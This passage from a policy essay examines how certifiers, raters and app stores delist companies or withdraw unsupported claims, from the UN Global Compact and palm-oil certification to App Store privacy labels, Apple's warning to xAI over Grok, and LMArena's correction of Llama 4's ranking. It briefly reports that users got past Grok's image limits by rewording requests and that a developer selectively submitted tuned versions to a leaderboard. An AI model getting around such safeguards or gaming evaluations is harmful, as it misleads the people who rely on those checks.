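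The Compact often uses this rule. It expelled 657 companies in 2014 (UN Global Compact, 2015). The 372 expelled in the second half of that year were about 10 percent of the participants due to report. By 2025, the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 19,167 departures since the scheme began, although some of these members had asked to leave.

But these companies were delisted for failing to report, whatever their conduct. The Compact acknowledges that it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor its members' performance. It can delist a company for serious abuses, but normally only as a last resort, after the company has admitted them or a court or similar body has found it guilty. A member that files a report full of unsupported claims is therefore much less likely to be delisted than one that files nothing.

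Investors seem to notice the warning. Amer (2018), in *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, found that companies marked "non-communicating" lost an average of 1.6 percent of their share value over five trading days, relative to their expected returns. For a company worth $5 billion, that is $80 million. Some of the fall may reflect investors' suspicion that a company that misses its report has other problems. Companies without traded shares can't suffer this loss, and *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), a study of 15,853 business participants, found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones.

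The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, gives companies 24 months to submit a target after they commit to one. Until February 2023, it silently deleted those that missed the deadline from its list. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) reconstructed the list from archived monthly copies of the website and found that anyone relying on the current version could miss up to a quarter of the firms that took part in the early years. SBTi now keeps these companies on its list and marks them "commitment removed".

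In March 2024, SBTi applied this mark to 239 of the 590 companies that had made net-zero pledges, according to Bloomberg. Microsoft, Walmart and Unilever were among the 239. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* reports that only 17 of the 239 had gone on to get a net-zero target validated by late 2025. Many still had shorter-term targets that SBTi had approved.

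The removed companies mostly kept making their own promises. Microsoft said in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that the decision "in no way impacts" its pursuit of its goals. Unilever still promises net zero by 2039, under a different definition from SBTi's. Carrefour, a French retailer, had its interim targets validated by another organisation. These responses show that a company can lose its place on the best-known list without changing what it tells customers, though they don't show that the promises are empty.

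The public removals apparently didn't frighten other companies away, as net-zero submissions to SBTi more than doubled in 2024.

### Removal after a judgement

A missed deadline is easy to prove. It takes more work, and more nerve, to decide that a company doesn't deserve its label.

In 2021, new EU disclosure rules led fund managers to write more about sustainability in their documents. The number of European funds that Morningstar tagged as sustainable rose from 3,444 to 6,147 in six months. Morningstar's analysts then reread the funds' annual reports and prospectuses and tightened the criteria for the tag. In February 2022 they removed it from more than 1,200 funds, about one in five, according to Bloomberg's *ESG Funds Managing $1 Trillion Are Stripped of Sustainable Tag by Morningstar*. The number of tagged funds fell to 4,461, which Portfolio Adviser notes was 27 percent below its peak.

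Bloomberg put the money involved at more than $1 trillion and Professional Adviser put it at $1.4 trillion, while Financial Advisor reported that Morningstar had no precise figure. In August 2022, Bloomberg's *‘ESG’ Stripped From 23% of EU Sustainable Funds in Fresh Review* reported that Morningstar had rejected almost a quarter of the funds that claim under EU rules to "promote" sustainability. One of Morningstar's criteria was that a fund must do more than avoid industries such as tobacco and coal.

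Morningstar could act quickly because it owned the tag and needed nobody's consent. It was also correcting its own mistake, since it had awarded many of the tags based on the funds' descriptions of themselves. The funds kept their names and stayed on sale. Some investors who search by tag presumably stopped finding them, but it is unclear how much money this cost the funds. ESMA's rules on fund names, which led hundreds of funds to make changes, came more than two years later.

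The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which certifies producers, suspended the palm oil company IOI's certification in 2016 after a complaint that IOI had illegally cleared forest in Indonesia and planted on peatland. IOI admitted clearing peatland but denied planting oil palms on it. The suspension took effect on 1 April, according to the RSPO's *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification* (2016). RepRisk reports that IOI appealed and sued the RSPO in Zurich, then dropped the lawsuit in June and agreed to cooperate.

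FoodNavigator's *IOI starts long journey to win back major customers* (2016) reported that by August, IOI had lost 26 corporate customers, including Unilever, Nestlé and Mars, and its shares had fallen 18 percent since the announcement. The shares had been volatile before, so the suspension may not explain the whole fall. The RSPO reinstated the company on 8 August. IOI had to keep filing quarterly progress reports, and independent experts were to inspect its plantations after a year (IOI Group, 2016).

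Greenpeace objected that the RSPO had relied on promises. Several customers seemed to agree. Nestlé said it would wait for independent experts to verify improvements on the ground, and Reuters found other large buyers holding off too.

The RSPO could take away only IOI's certificate, but the suspension hurt IOI because big food companies had decided not to buy palm oil without one. China and India, which made up about 30 percent of global imports, didn't ask for certificates, according to *Palm plantations shaken by the green body they helped create* in The Sun (Malaysia). An AI safety certificate would likewise have little effect until large customers, such as banks or governments, refused to buy without it.

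| Removal | Reason | What the companies lost | Whether they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compact, 2014 | No report for two years | Membership | Unclear |
| SBTi, 2024 | Missed deadline | Recognition of their pledge | 17 of 239 had a net-zero target validated by late 2025 |
| Morningstar, 2022 | Documents did not justify the tag | The tag | Unclear |
| RSPO and IOI, 2016 | Alleged forest clearance and planting on peat | 26 customers and up to 18% of share value | IOI adopted a new plan and accepted inspections |

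### Labels that app stores display but do not check

Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Developers fill in the labels, which list the data their apps collect. Apple states that it hasn't verified the information.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data the apps sent over the internet with their privacy labels. They found that 3,423 apps (67 percent) broke Apple's rules, nearly all by leaving data, or the reason for collecting it, off the label. This is not an estimate for the whole store, because the researchers chose the apps from a set of 366,685 partly for handling sensitive data or having labels that conflicted with their privacy policies.

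Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, found a far lower figure for Google's Spanish store, where 188 of 2,441 apps (7.7 percent) sent data that their labels left out. But they ran each app for only five minutes, two without touching it and three with random taps. Such a test seldom gets past a login page, so it will miss much of what an app collects. Moran and colleagues also warn that their comparison covered only some types of data. A store therefore could not use a test like this to support a claim that 92 percent of its labels were accurate.

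Stores could easily compare the label with the developer's own privacy policy. Moran and colleagues found that the two disagreed in 71 percent of the 2,047 apps for which they had both. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) put the figure at over 90 percent of 6,051 apps. That figure exaggerates the problem, because software compared up to 28 items per app and even rare misreadings add up. If it misread 5 percent of items at random, a perfectly consistent app with 28 items would still have a 76 percent chance of showing at least one mismatch (1 − 0.95²⁸). Such errors are less likely to explain the study's finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagreed.

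Many developers probably don't know what their apps collect, because they build in code from advertising and analytics companies. Xiao and colleagues found that 14 of 18 such companies gave developers incomplete, wrong or vague advice on filling in the privacy label. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found 64 that collected data their labels expressly denied collecting. This was much more common with other companies' code than with the developers' own. A small firm that builds a tutoring app on a large developer's model would have the same problem with a safety label, because it can't know how the model was tested. A store would have to get that part of the label from the model's developer.

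The labels have also had little effect. According to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), most users in one study were unaware of Apple's labels, and another study, which compared 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced the labels, concluded that the labels had not changed how apps used data.

Age ratings have a similar weakness, because they depend on developers' answers to a questionnaire. Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI cites ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's store. According to the complaint, as reported by Fox 10 Phoenix, this rating indicates that the app contains "infrequent" profanity, sexual content and violence. Unlike a film, a chatbot can't be reviewed in full, because it produces new text in every conversation. To check the rating, a store would have to define "infrequent", for example as fewer than one conversation in 500, and run thousands of test conversations from teenagers'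 accounts. Even with an accurate rating, parents would not know how the chatbot responds to a suicidal child.

### Apple and Grok

Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Many of the images appeared on Musk's social network X. Senators and campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps from their stores.

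The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026) reports that Apple found that X and Grok broke its rules on offensive content and demanded a plan for moderating them. Apple rejected xAI's first update as inadequate. After a second round, it judged that X had mostly fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned xAI that it could remove Grok. It later approved a further update, and Grok stayed in the store throughout.

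The threat seems to have worked in part, since xAI restricted image editing while Apple was pressing it. But NBC News found that users could still get around some of the limits by rewording their requests. Apple did not tell the public about the episode, which came to light in April, when NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent to three senators in January (MacTech, 2026). Parents who looked at Grok's App Store page that January could not have learned that Apple considered the app in breach of its rules.

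The senators contrasted the stores' slowness to act on Grok with their "speedy decisions" to remove other apps, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes an older suspicion that Apple and Google are lenient with apps from rich companies with many users, such as Meta. One case can't prove this, but a public record of warnings would let outsiders compare how stores treat large and small developers.

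### Who else could delist an AI claim

App stores are the most visible intermediaries, but six others have some power over AI developers.

| Intermediary | Present rule | A removal or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplaces | Sellers must generally describe their products accurately | Microsoft sold DeepSeek's model but kept its app out of the Windows store |
| Model hubs | Uploaders describe their own models; hubs ban some harmful content | Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022 |
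| Leaderboards | Rules on which version of a model a developer may enter | LMArena corrected Llama 4's ranking in 2025 |
| Public buyers | Terms in each contract | US agencies dropped Anthropic in 2026 |
| Insurers | A false answer on an application can void the policy | Travelers cancelled a manufacturer's cyber policy in 2022 |
| Index providers | Published criteria for membership | S&P dropped Tesla from an ESG index in 2022 |

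The leaderboard case is the closest to a false claim about a leading model. On LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation and mentioned this in its announcement, but the version customers could download was different. Within about a week, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and ranked the released version, which came 32nd.

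LMArena could act quickly because it only had to establish which version Meta had submitted. It also corrected the ranking by adding the right entry, which did not harm Meta's customers.

Researchers then reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the top score would have been about 20 points too high. A safety leaderboard would need to ban such selection or publish every attempt. LMArena ranks models by users' preferences, not safety, so a high rank there is not evidence that a model is safe.

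Insurers can punish a false statement without defining "safe" or "secure". International Control Services, an American manufacturer, told its insurer, Travelers, that it protected its accounts with a second login check. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used the check only for its firewall, and the company agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask an AI developer equally specific questions, such as how many weeks outsiders had to test the model. But insurers usually check the answers only after a loss, and the largest developers may be rich enough to go without insurance.

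Index providers and model hubs have weaker tools. When S&P removed Tesla from its ESG index, Elon Musk called ESG a scam and the company kept selling cars. Tesla returned to the index about a year later, having disclosed more about its environmental record. A hub can stop new downloads of a model, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and pass it on.

A public buyer can do more, because it can refuse to pay. A July 2025 executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay for shutting its model down. "Neutral" is about as hard to test as "safe", so officials have a lot of discretion over which vendors to punish.

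In these cases, no leading AI developer lost a listing for lacking evidence for a safety claim. The intermediaries mostly objected to content, data handling or the version submitted.

### Dependence and arbitrary removal

Intermediaries often have a stake in the developers they list. Google's Gemini competes with other chatbots in Google's app store. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell its models through their cloud services, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI. LMArena now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Cloud companies also make their own safety claims about the models they offer. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's model to its cloud service in January 2025, it said the model had passed "rigorous red teaming", meaning tests by people trying to make it misbehave. If that claim lacked support, Microsoft would have to withdraw its own statement.

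Intermediaries with competing interests may be too harsh as well as too lenient. xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging among other things that the App Store favoured ChatGPT, which Apple had built into its phones. If Apple had removed Grok five months later, xAI would surely have called it an attack on a competitor, regardless of the evidence about the images.

Intermediaries are more likely to be lenient when a product has few substitutes. Nestlé could buy palm oil from other producers when the RSPO suspended IOI, but few business customers could replace an AI model so easily. An app store would also anger its own customers by removing ChatGPT, which has nearly half the American market, according to Arizona's complaint. Even after removal, people could still use the chatbot on the web, and those who had already installed the app could generally keep it.

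A powerful buyer can also drop a developer for reasons unrelated to false claims. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge blocked the order in March. In effect, the government tried to delist a developer for keeping its own safety limits. If delisting became common without rules on evidence, developers might worry more about an intermediary's politics than about whether their claims would pass its checks.

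The EU's Digital Services Act already requires app stores that remove an app to give the developer reasons and a way to complain, and California's register of auditors has similar safeguards. These procedures take time, but they make it harder for an intermediary to invent a reason for removing a rival.

### Withdrawing the label and leaving the product on sale

An intermediary can withdraw an unsupported claim, badge or rating and leave a popular product on sale, rather than remove the product or do nothing. This penalizes the developer for the false claim itself and lets existing customers keep using the product.

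The smaller penalty may also deter developers more, because they will believe the threat. Suppose removal from an app store would cost a developer $160 million, as in the earlier example, but the store would remove the app in only one proven case in a hundred. The expected loss would be $1.6 million. If losing a "suitable for teenagers" label would cost $20 million, and the store withdrew it in half of proven cases, the expected loss would be $10 million.

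Age ratings would be a good place for app stores to start. If a store found a chatbot's 13+ rating unjustified, it could raise the rating to 18+. The app would then disappear from the phones of children whose parents had set an age limit, but adults could keep using it. The store could reverse the change within a day if the developer proved the store wrong.

For written claims, a store could ask a developer to supply its evidence by a fixed date. If nothing arrived, the store would replace the claim on the product's page with a notice such as "Claim withdrawn on 1 June because the developer supplied no evidence". Like the Global Compact, the store would only have to check whether a document had arrived. A developer could still send weak evidence, so the store should publish what it receives for researchers to criticise. The notice should stay up for a set period even after the developer drops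 the claim, because customers who relied on the claim may return months later.

The developer could still repeat the claim on its own website, as Microsoft did with its climate goals. But a dated notice would give a state attorney general a public record that the developer had failed to support the claim when asked, and knew this when it published anything afterwards.

Withdrawing a label helps only people who rely on it. The women in Grok's images had not chosen the app or read its description, so a notice on its page would not have helped them. When a product harms people who never use it, the store has to remove the app or make the developer switch off the feature.
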